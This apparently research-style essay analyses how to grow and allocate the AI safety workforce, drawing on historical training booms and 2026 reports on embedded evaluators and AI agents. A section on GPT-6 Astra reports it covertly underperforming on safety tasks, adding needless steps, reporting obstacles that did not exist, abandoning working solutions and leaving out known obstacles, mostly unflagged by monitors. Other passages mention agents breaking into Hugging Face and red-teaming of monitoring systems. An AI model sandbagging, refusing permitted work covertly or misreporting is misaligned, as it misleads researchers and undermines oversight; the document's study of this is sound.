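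Other reactor programmes of the period did worse. An accident at a small US Army reactor killed three operators in January 1961, and that July a reactor leak on the Soviet submarine *K-19* killed eight of its crew within weeks. But Rickover controlled how companies designed, built and inspected his reactors as well as who operated them, so training can explain only part of his programme's better record.

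Long practice on a prototype works when engineers know what a correct response looks like. In AI safety, this kind of practice would suit the people who guard a dangerous model or respond when an AI agent escapes its permitted environment. They could rehearse on an isolated system, where a mistake does no harm.

### The boom in American physics

The United States quickly expanded its training of physics researchers after the Second World War. The historian David Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, found that American universities had doubled their yearly output of physics doctorates every 13 years before the war and doubled it every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951. The postwar rate overstates the expansion, because the war had emptied the graduate schools, but growth continued long after the veterans had graduated. The number of American institutions awarding physics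 doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

Part of the second wave of growth rested on a misread statistic. In the 1950s, two Russian émigrés, Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT, studied how many scientists and engineers the Soviet Union was training. DeWitt's figures seemed to show that it was producing two to three times as many graduates in these fields as the United States. Both men warned against simple comparisons, partly because many Soviet students took correspondence courses and never entered a laboratory.

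Officials and newspapers repeated the ratio without the warnings. It covered engineering, agriculture and health but left out science and mathematics. Adding science and mathematics and removing agriculture and health reduced the Soviet lead to a tenth of its size. The United States led two to one in physics.

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and leading physicists used the shock to argue for more training. Less than a year later, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for education. It paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, at a time when American universities awarded about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. In Britain, which had no such response, the number of physics doctorates grew no faster than the number of doctorates overall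 during the following decade.

The new physicists found jobs easily at first, and until the mid-1960s more employers than applicants registered with the American Institute of Physics' placement service. Then the Defense Department began to doubt that paying for basic research at universities was worthwhile, the government stopped exempting graduate students from the draft, and federal spending on defence and education fell.

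In 1968, according to Optica, nearly 1,000 applicants came to the American Physical Society's annual meeting, where employers advertised 253 jobs. In 1971, 1,053 people registered for 53 jobs. These figures exaggerate the shortage of jobs because they come from one placement service and exclude people who found work through a supervisor or left physics. But the number of new physics doctorates also fell by 47 per cent from its peak in 1971 to 1980, compared with only about 8 per cent across all fields.

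Economists often explain such swings with the cobweb model. A shortage raises pay, which attracts students, who finish several years later and create a surplus. Pay then falls, students stay away, and the next shortage begins. Kaiser instead compares the boom to a speculative bubble, in which physicists, politicians and journalists reinforced one another's enthusiasm. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, nevertheless concluded that nobody had produced accurate forecasts of the supply and demand for scientists. AI safety also has poor statistics on its workforce, so a funder could easily base a training target on a headcount that is wrong by a factor of two.

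### How larger classes changed teaching

In the 1930s, Robert Oppenheimer lectured on quantum mechanics at Berkeley to about two dozen students at a time. Nearly a fifth of his lecture notes covered what the theory meant, including why it predicts only probabilities. By the mid-1950s, such courses typically had 40 to 60 students, and those at Berkeley and MIT had more than 100.

Kaiser (2020), in *Quantum Legacies*, compared lecture notes from departments of different sizes and found that classes three times as large spent about a fifth as much of their time on conceptual puzzles. Lothar Nordheim, who taught a dozen students at Duke in 1950, opened with those puzzles. Freeman Dyson, who had nearly three times as many students at Cornell, told them he would not follow the textbook closely because it had "too much philosophy".

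In the early 1950s, when ten to twelve new students arrived a year, Stanford's physicists kept notes on each student's oral examination. As the yearly intake rose towards 37, they stopped keeping notes and replaced essays in the written examination with calculations, which are quicker to mark. Berkeley's physics department had more than 200 graduate students, and it let a young theorist go because his research was too difficult to divide into thesis topics for them.

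Once enrolments fell, much of this reversed. Only 16 students entered Stanford's department in 1972, and that year 40 per cent of the problems in its examination asked for a short answer or an essay, nearly double the share in the previous decade. Kaiser also looked at the 6,261 problems in 33 American textbooks from 1949 to 1979. Only about 10 per cent asked students to discuss their results in words, but in one book published after the crash more than half did.

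In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) considered other explanations for why teachers dropped the puzzles of quantum mechanics. The puzzles were still unsolved, so teachers had not lost interest in them. Wartime work may have made physicists more practical, but Nordheim and others still taught the old way after years on military projects. The kind of course students took also didn't match the kind of job they later got. Professors who like discussion may have preferred smaller departments, which would account for part of the difference between universities, but not for why Stanford changed its examinations when enrollments rose and changed them back when they fell.

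Kaiser doesn't think standards dropped. Students in the 1950s and 1960s solved problems that leading physicists couldn't have solved a decade or two earlier. They became better at calculation but had less practice in asking what the calculations meant. For AI safety, that would mean more people who can run experiments and fewer who can tell whether an experiment bears on the danger. The field already finds it harder to train people to make that judgment than to run experiments.

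The boom also narrowed the range of people who entered physics. Women earned about a sixth of physics bachelor's degrees in the 1930s, but about 4 per cent soon after the war. An expansion that relies on whoever is easiest to recruit can overlook many capable people.

### Doubling the medical research budget

The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of biomedical research in the United States, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 66 per cent after adjusting for the rising cost of research. Congress and the Bush administration then more or less froze the budget, and inflation began to reduce its value.

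In *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found no dramatic increase in good research after the expansion. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew steadily, but no faster than before, and the share of American scientific articles that were in biology and medicine did not rise. Papers can appear years after the funding, and counting them doesn't measure their importance, so this is only weak evidence that the extra spending achieved little.

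The evidence about careers is stronger. During the doubling, the NIH gave more and larger grants and funded about a quarter of applications. Laboratories hired many more postdocs, who hold temporary research posts after a doctorate and usually hope to lead their own group. From 2003 to 2006, the NIH protected the value of each grant but cut the number of new awards by 20 per cent.

Applications kept rising, because researchers who feared losing their laboratories applied repeatedly. By 2007, successful researchers were submitting roughly two proposals for each award. The time they spent on the extra proposals produced no research. Freeman and Van Reenen also suspected that the competition would push people towards low-risk research topics.

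Their own figures show real spending down about 11 per cent in 2007 but still nearly 50 per cent higher than in 1998, which seems to contradict their claim that the cuts had largely undone the doubling. Laboratories were in trouble despite having far more money than nine years earlier, because they had expected further growth and hired for it.

This happens when growth stops, even if nobody cuts the budget. A field of 1,000 people that loses a tenth of them in a year and adds 200 posts has 300 openings. If it then stays at 1,200 people, it has only 120 openings the next year, so a training system that still produces 300 people produces 180 too many.

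Most of the harm falls on junior researchers, because they do most of the hands-on work and have the least secure jobs. They were already waiting longer to become independent. The average age at which scientists won their first main NIH grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005, and the share of grants going to scientists aged 35 or younger fell from 22 per cent in 1980 to 3 per cent in 2005. The doubling of the NIH budget neither caused nor stopped this trend. Most of the new money went through the existing system, in which senior scientists held the grants and younger ones worked for them.

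### Fast growth or steady growth?

| Programme | Speed | Evidence of quality | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Within Industry | 1.75 million certificates in five years | productivity up 6% within a year, 27% after ten | closed in 1945, but firms kept the gains |
| Nuclear navy | 82 missile-submarine crews in under eight years | no reactor accidents reported | funding continued |
| American physics | doctorates doubled every 1.7 years, 1945–51 | more calculation, less discussion | doctorates fell 47% from 1971 to 1980 |
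| NIH | budget doubled in five years | no visible jump in publications | new awards cut 20%, 2003–06 |

TWI could close without leaving anyone out of work, because its instructors had other jobs and its students were already employed. Physics and medical research, however, trained people for jobs that depended on the same funders as the training. AI safety fellowships are in much the same position, because many of the jobs fellows want depend on a few donors.

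Freeman and Van Reenen recommend gradual increases because costs tend to rise faster than the number of people hired. For example, if the disruption caused by hiring rises with the square of the number of recruits each year, adding 1,000 people evenly over ten years causes half as much total disruption as adding them evenly over five.

However, the slower plan provides only about 1,250 person-years of work over the first five years, against 2,500 for the faster one. Delay mattered little in medical research, where a discovery made in 2010 was worth nearly as much as the same discovery in 2005. If Patel's forecast for AI is right, safety research finished after 2030 may be worth far less than research finished before it, and a messy expansion could be better than an orderly one. The NIH's mistake is more relevant if Erdil's later date is right, because a researcher hired in 2027 would still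 be in mid-career when funding stopped growing.

Funders could reduce the harm without slowing hiring. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each grant, which the institution would save to support researchers when funding levels off. They would also favour younger scientists over equally good older ones, who have fewer years left to use what they learn. If Coefficient Giving set aside a tenth of the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026, that $100 million could support 200 people for a year at $500,000 each while they looked for other work.

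## How do organisations divide scarce experts among tasks?

Even a fast expansion takes a year or more to produce people who can work without close supervision. Until then, much depends on how existing experts spend their time. In principle, an organisation should assign an expert's next hour to the task where it reduces risk most, after subtracting the opportunity cost, which is the good that hour would have done elsewhere.

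Experts' time is best divided according to how much another hour would add to each task, which can be little even when the task as a whole is vital. Testing new models may be a team's most important work, yet a tenth tester may add less than the first person to look at a neglected problem.

### Two experts and two tasks

Suppose that in a month Ana can run six safety tests or supervise three newcomers, while Ben can run four tests or supervise one newcomer. Ana is better at both jobs, but she gives up only two tests for each newcomer she supervises, while Ben gives up four. She therefore has a comparative advantage in supervision, which means that she gives up less than Ben to do it. Ben has a comparative advantage in testing, although he is the slower tester. A manager with a release coming up might well put Ana on testing anyway, because she is faster.

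| Arrangement | Tests | Newcomers supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Ana tests, Ben supervises | 6 | 1 |
| Each spends half the month on each task | 5 | 2 |
| Ana supervises for two thirds of the month and tests for the rest, Ben tests | 6 | 2 |
| Ana supervises, Ben tests | 4 | 3 |

The third arrangement is better than the first two, whatever a test or a newcomer is worth. To choose between the third and the fourth, the manager has to judge how many tests supervising one newcomer is worth. If it is worth between two and four, Ana should supervise full time and Ben should test. Below two, both should test, and above four, both should supervise. The manager only needs a good idea of which range the value falls in.

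### When nobody can measure the benefit

Experts may be unable to give even a range for what a project is worth. A test gives a result within weeks, but research on detecting hidden goals may produce nothing for years, and then helps only if a company uses it. Suppose a project would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth if it succeeded. With a 2 per cent chance of success, the expected cut is 0.2 per cent. But an expert would struggle to rule out a chance of success of 0.2 per cent or 10 per cent, and the project would be worth fifty times as much at 10 per cent as at 0.2 per cent.

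The value of one person's hour also depends on what colleagues are doing. Finding a weakness in a safeguard reduces risk only if an engineer has time to fix it. So a team with many testers and no one to fix what they find gains little from another tester, however good.

Without a measure of risk, organisations probably rely on visible signals such as deadlines, papers and funders' requests, which favour work with quick results. The rule is still useful where the differences are large. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood Research each spent three weeks. Nobody can say how much risk those nine person-weeks removed, but the testers found weaknesses that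 the companies' own staff had missed, and few other uses of the same time could have achieved as much.

### Research and implementation inside the companies

MATS found that implementation at the frontier companies is a separate job from safety research. Outsiders can't study it because it consists largely of trade-offs within each company's own systems.

The companies have a further reason to fill these posts with their own product engineers. Moving an engineer takes time away from product work but not from safety research, whereas a safety researcher who took the job would leave a gap that is harder to fill. But if product managers decide which engineers are free, a finished safety method can wait a long time for someone to build it into a product.

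Outsiders could become more useful for this work with practice. Employers told MATS that fellows should get access to a large shared codebase, where they would learn to navigate other people's code and propose changes to it. Implementers would spend less time training a fellow who can already do that. For now, the companies mostly consider outside candidates for research, especially people who know how to evaluate language models.

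The testing teams sit between the two jobs. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in late 2024, when Logan Graham ran it and Newton Cheng led its cybersecurity tests. That October, the team ran thousands of tests on the company's newest model. Cheng could click a button to start a thousand copies of a model trying to hack simulated targets, so the experts' time must have gone mainly into designing the tests and judging the results.

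### Work with a deadline

Anthropic had promised that if a model came close to certain dangerous abilities, the company would delay its release until fixes were in place. A test that supports this promise has to finish before the release. Long-term research has no such deadline, and postponing it by another two weeks always looks harmless.

A team of ten has about 480 person-weeks of working time a year. If each model release occupies five people for three weeks, four releases a year use an eighth of that time, and twelve use more than a third. Research probably loses more time than this, because people who leave a difficult problem for three weeks need time to get back into it.

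Outside testers have even less control over their timetable. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's earlier models o3 and o4-mini before release, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR thought it could have got better performance from the models with more effort, so the rush made the results less informative. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

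The same experts have to respond to incidents, prepare for hearings and review company reports. In the ten weeks from the end of August 2026, METR published a pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5, its president's written testimony to the US Senate about incidents involving AI agents, a warning that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, the monitoring test at OpenAI, and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It also had to explain two security incidents of its own. METR has 25 technical staff and must also build a new set of test tasks.

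An evaluator can regain some control over its schedule by choosing the dates of an assessment. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single four-week window. A fixed window lets the evaluator plan which staff will be free, and the design work serves four companies instead of one. But this kind of assessment can't replace a check on a model that is about to go on sale.

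### Six people at Anthropic

Since October 2026, METR has had six of its evaluators embedded at Anthropic, the company they assess. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

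If all six are technical staff, METR has committed almost a quarter of its technical team to one company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Six people with an employee's access also each receive as many documents as an employee, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the material.

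Others in the same industry were more enthusiastic. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for, and Darin Fredde of Ridge Security thought evaluators would find more if they could see how a company reached its answers as well as the answers. All three men work for security firms, which may gain business if outside testing becomes normal.

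Krell and the enthusiasts can both be right, because a small team is much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If a share *p* of a company's incident records contains a serious problem and evaluators read *n* of them at random,

*chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

Someone who reads 60 records at random will almost certainly find a problem if one record in ten has one, but has only a 45 per cent chance if the rate is one in a hundred. Skilled evaluators do better than this because they know where to look. Still, a clean report from six people is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, though a worrying report could be very strong evidence of a problem.

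Confidentiality makes the six embedded evaluators harder to support. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, so they can't help when the team is busy. Companies and evaluators have also discussed a ban on working inside two companies at once, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Under such a ban, four companies that each wanted six evaluators would need 24 people, nearly as many as METR's entire technical staff. The ban might also lead Anthropic to show evaluators more, since it withholds its architecture partly because they may also work for its competitors.

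Evaluators can cover more work with the same staff by specialising. METR took on the automated research and misalignment sections of Anthropic's August report, while SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. METR's staff could presumably learn enough biology to write a passable review, but that would take time from work that SecureBio's staff can't do.

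### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI divided the work more finely when it announced its own embedded assessors on 16 November. The details below come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Stated size or length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | six people for four months |
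| METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | one training run at first |
| Transluce | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | what happens inside models during training | not stated |

Apollo has two person-years to assess four separate claims about OpenAI's models. That may be enough to examine each one carefully, because Apollo knows in advance what it has to check. But such narrow tasks can leave important questions unexamined. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

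The plan also doesn't cover OpenAI's incidents, which METR had asked to study. In the best-known one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says 80 incidents showed a loss of control. If each took two investigators three weeks, as the monitoring test did, a team of six would need 80 weeks to investigate them all, so evaluators would have to choose a few.

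In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

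Restrictions like these use up expert time. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. Bargaining over access takes time away from looking for problems, and an assessor who can't ask an engineer what a record means may need days to work it out. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, but it could make some assessors' time twice as valuable more easily than anyone could double their number.

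### What fellowship projects reveal

Fellowships also allocate people, by deciding which projects newcomers can join. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentor groups that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had published, and labelled each by research theme. Garg, who had been applying to fellowships, regards each project as a bet on where the next researchers should train.

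In mentorship programmes, the mentors mostly choose which problems fellows work on. SPAR's list for spring 2026 has 137 projects, each under named mentors, and Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* likewise offers fellows the chance to work with particular people from AI companies, government and nonprofits. If each mentor takes two fellows, a theme with 20 willing mentors gets 40 places, while a more urgent problem that only two people understand gets four. Counts by theme therefore show where mentors are, and are poor evidence of where the need is greatest.

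The number of projects can also differ from the number of places, since one project may take several people. Themes overlap too. One SPAR project on detecting internal signs of deception in AI agents is labelled alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability.

Popular themes may stay popular for years, because today's fellows become mentors in the subjects they learned. A funder who thinks a theme is neglected would probably do better to pay one of its few experts to mentor than to add fellowship places and let applicants choose.

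### Research, mentoring, managing or grants?

Senior people face the same choice about their own time, and it makes sense for them to compare themselves with whoever would do the job if they didn't. MATS turns away most prospective mentors, so the field may lose little when a researcher declines a mentoring place there, provided the next person on the list is nearly as good.

Mentors can also keep the part of the job they do best. In *Arthur Conmy*, a MATS page for applicants, Conmy offers an hour of group meetings a week, with extra meetings fairly often. Conmy finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast from scratch, and so looks for fellows who already work fast. In MATS's spring 2024 extension programme, research managers took on weekly meetings and help with conference papers, which mentors would otherwise have had to do.

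Grantmaking can be a good use of a skilled researcher's time because the sums involved are large. Suppose a researcher spends a month helping to distribute $10 million and chooses well enough for the money to do 5 per cent more good. That month of lost research has produced a gain worth $500,000, enough to pay for a year of one person's work at the cost assumed earlier. The trade is a bad one if the recipients can't find anyone to hire, or if the researcher chooses no better than the fund's usual staff.

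A month may not be long enough to choose grants well. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) describes recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applications, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support. He worked well beyond the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 and still couldn't investigate every promising applicant seriously, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. He advises small donors to check a charity only as much as is worth their time.

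Management is harder to do in month-long stints, because a team needs the same manager from week to week. It can also take a connector away from the work that is hardest to replace. MATS suspects that people who set new research agendas are worth more to the field than extra people on existing ones. A small organisation whose only connector is also its manager should probably look for a manager among experienced project leads in other fields, to free the connector's time.

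## Do AI agents relieve the shortage of people?

AI agents mostly did not relieve the shortage of people in summer 2025. They scored only 30 to 40 per cent in the trial that Schons and colleagues set for consultancies. Agents have improved a great deal since then. If they can now do part of an expert's work, or answer questions newcomers would otherwise ask a mentor, the field could gain capacity without waiting for people to finish training.

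### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives the most detailed figures. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

OpenAI made these estimates itself, using tasks that its researchers had chosen to delegate to agents. It warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks the researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Such changes could also hide progress, because people give harder tasks to an agent they have learned to trust.

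An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time. Suppose a researcher checks every result and redoes each failure from scratch. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and checking takes a share *v* of the time the task would take by hand,

*share of the time the researcher still spends = v + (1 − p).*

The agent therefore saves time only if *p* is greater than *v*. The next table applies this condition to OpenAI's success rates. Two of the rates, for technical questions and for building environments, come from the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

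| Work | Success rate | Time still needed if checking takes 10% | If checking takes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 31% | 51% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 38% | 58% |
| All two-to-four-hour tasks | 46% | 64% | 84% |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 75% | 95% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% | 81% | 101% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% | 85% | 105% |

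The figures in the table are somewhat pessimistic, since a failed attempt often contains something usable, but they also rest on the optimistic assumption that the researcher notices every failure.

METR is building new test tasks, but building test environments is among the jobs agents do worst. Agents could help more with watching runs and drafting reports, since TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* gives a success rate of 69 per cent for communication tasks. People still decide what to test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning as of August.

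Agents are also expensive. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days at that rate. That is more than METR's top advertised salary for running evaluations, though OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models. The expense may still be worthwhile for a field with more money than staff. METR avoids some of it through free access to AI companies' models, but part of its capacity then depends on companies it assesses.

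### How much faster is research going?

Completing tasks is useful only if it brings results closer, and the best evidence on whether it does comes from Anthropic. METR spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed around 15 of its staff. In November 2026 it published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

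METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Most of that came from people working with AI rather than agents working alone. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

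Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. Those using its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such estimates have been wrong before. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites METR's finding that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. The tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, although METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer ones made them faster.

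The amount of code produced does not settle the question either. Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code a day in spring 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa calculated that the increase still implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good as the old. Kwa (2026) adds that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did.

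A lower estimate comes from OpenAI's staff survey, which asked researchers how much of their team they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 per cent. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, agents raise output per person by about two thirds. The question was hypothetical, but it made researchers compare agents directly with colleagues, as a short-staffed employer has to do.

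### The work that still takes a person

A twelvefold gain for individuals can coexist with a mere doubling of progress if part of the work doesn't get any faster. Let *s* be the share of the original work that still takes an expert as long as before, and *k* the factor by which agents speed up the rest. Then

*speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/k).*

If 30 per cent of the work needs expert judgement and agents make the other 70 per cent ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.07) ≈ 2.7 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

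| Share that still needs an expert | Rest 3 times faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If *k* is 12, doubling the overall pace would mean that about 45 per cent of the process was no faster than before. That share could include waiting for computing power as well as human thought. It is more likely, however, that the staff overestimated their own gains too.

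A 2.7-fold gain would be very large for AI safety, since the workforce would need about five years to grow that much at 20 to 25 per cent a year. But automation also makes experts scarcer relative to the work. Their judgement took 30 per cent of the team's time before automation and takes 81 per cent (0.3 ÷ 0.37) of the time the job needs afterwards, and people who only ran experiments can't take over that part of the work.

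Better agents will therefore help a team most if they take over some of the judgement. Cutting the expert's share of the work from 30 to 20 per cent, with everything else done ten times faster, raises the gain to 3.6. That is more than the team would gain if the share stayed at 30 per cent and everything else were instant.

People differ about how long experts will keep this advantage. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex, and one said it had supplied key insights, according to Infobae. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited every idea to people. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude could be leading the company's internal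 research by mid-2027. This only extends a trend, but a funder who plans on experts keeping their advantage for ten years is also making a forecast.

### When an agent holds back

Checking agents' work adds to what people have to do, and safety research may need more checking than other work. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on some safety projects without disclosing it. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days, then progressed quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

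OpenAI tested this with pairs of technically identical coding tasks, changing only names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking list in the safety version and 16 per cent in the other, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

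The gap almost disappeared when OpenAI excluded every run in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was deliberately obstructing safety research and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation, though it can't rule out motives that the reasoning did not reveal. In Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, an OpenAI employee says the model seems uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to get around safeguards. Nanda answers that an aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help. Both may be right, but whatever the model's motive, people relying on its results need to know when it is holding back.

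OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of these sessions as misbehaviour. In 0.25 per cent of safety requests from employees' everyday use, or one in 400, the model's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without saying so. Someone reading records of these requests at random would need to read about 280 to have an even chance of finding such a decision. The true rate is probably higher, because in OpenAI's tests most of the gap remained even when the reasoning contained no such decision.

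Reports of failure therefore need particular attention. If an agent wrongly reports that a method works, a researcher will usually try to build on it and may discover the mistake. If it wrongly reports that a method can't work, the researcher may drop the idea, and nobody will look at it again. Reports of success need checking too, because GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

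If checking takes 20 per cent of the time the automated work would have taken by hand, the gain in the example with 30 per cent expert judgement falls from 2.7 to about 2.0. At 40 per cent, it falls to about 1.5. A team can reduce the time spent checking by giving important tasks to a second model from another company as well, and having a person review only the results on which the two disagree. One employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, reported that Claude usually got videos about AI risk right at the first attempt, while Astra could take hours of corrections. That is one person's impression, and two models may make the same mistake, but extra computing power is easier to buy than an expert's time.

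Agents also speed up the companies' other research, which creates more safety work. If agents double the pace of AI development but make safety research only 1.5 times faster, the field does a quarter less safety research for each step of AI progress. It would then need a third more people to do as much per step as before. OpenAI has so far added human effort as well as agents. Its documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent from January to September 2026, through new hires and researchers who moved from other projects. The work grew fastest after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

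### Resolution's bet on automation

Resolution, the new nonprofit that Irving leads, wants each senior researcher to direct far more work than one person could do. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to spend heavily on AI agents. It expects to do the most good if automation succeeds on a large scale, in which case it would try to raise at least ten times its initial funding.

Resolution combines theory with experiments partly because each can expose errors in the other. If a theory predicts how a training method will behave and an experiment contradicts it, the team knows something is wrong before it pursues the idea further. Proofs also suit agents because a computer can check a proof that is fully formal. This could reduce the human checking that Astra's behaviour makes necessary. AI's recent progress in mathematics makes the plan more plausible.

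But a correct proof can fail to show whether a real model is safe, because it relies on simplified assumptions. People have to choose the definitions and decide which theorems matter, so *s* may remain large in the kind of research Resolution wants to do. Resolution accepts that its agents don't yet have the judgement of the best researchers. It intends to record how experts make such choices and use the data to improve the agents, but it is not confident that this will work in time.

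Access to models could be another difficulty. METR attributed Anthropic's speed-up to internal models that the public can't use. A nonprofit may have to use weaker models, or spend a lot on security before a company will let it use the strongest ones. A doubling of the pace inside Anthropic is therefore a poor guide to what Resolution or a university group can expect.

The employers Teichman interviewed for MATS expected connectors to become more valuable and automation to reduce the need for junior people who carry out experiments. If they are right, agents would ease the shortage of iterators, which training programmes can already help with, and worsen the shortage of connectors. Resolution's plan depends on the same few connectors, and it will multiply what they can do only if they can direct many projects without approving poor ones.

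### Who will be senior in five years?

Some researchers already prefer an agent to a human assistant. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather have the newest internal model than help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked 18 researchers whether its Mythos Preview model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it would have an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. According to Todd, none had thought this possible with the previous model. Anthropic suspected that the numbers for Mythos Preview would fall if the researchers discussed the question further.

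These are small polls of people at companies with nearly unlimited access to agents, and preferring an agent for this month's work does not mean wanting no junior colleagues. The risk is that each employer makes a sensible choice by using agents instead of juniors, and the field runs out of new experts. An employer who invests in training a junior researcher may later lose that person to a competitor. Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and it admits that this could hurt newcomers' chances. In the supervision model, going from two juniors per senior to one cuts the growth in supervisors from 23 to about 10 per cent a year.

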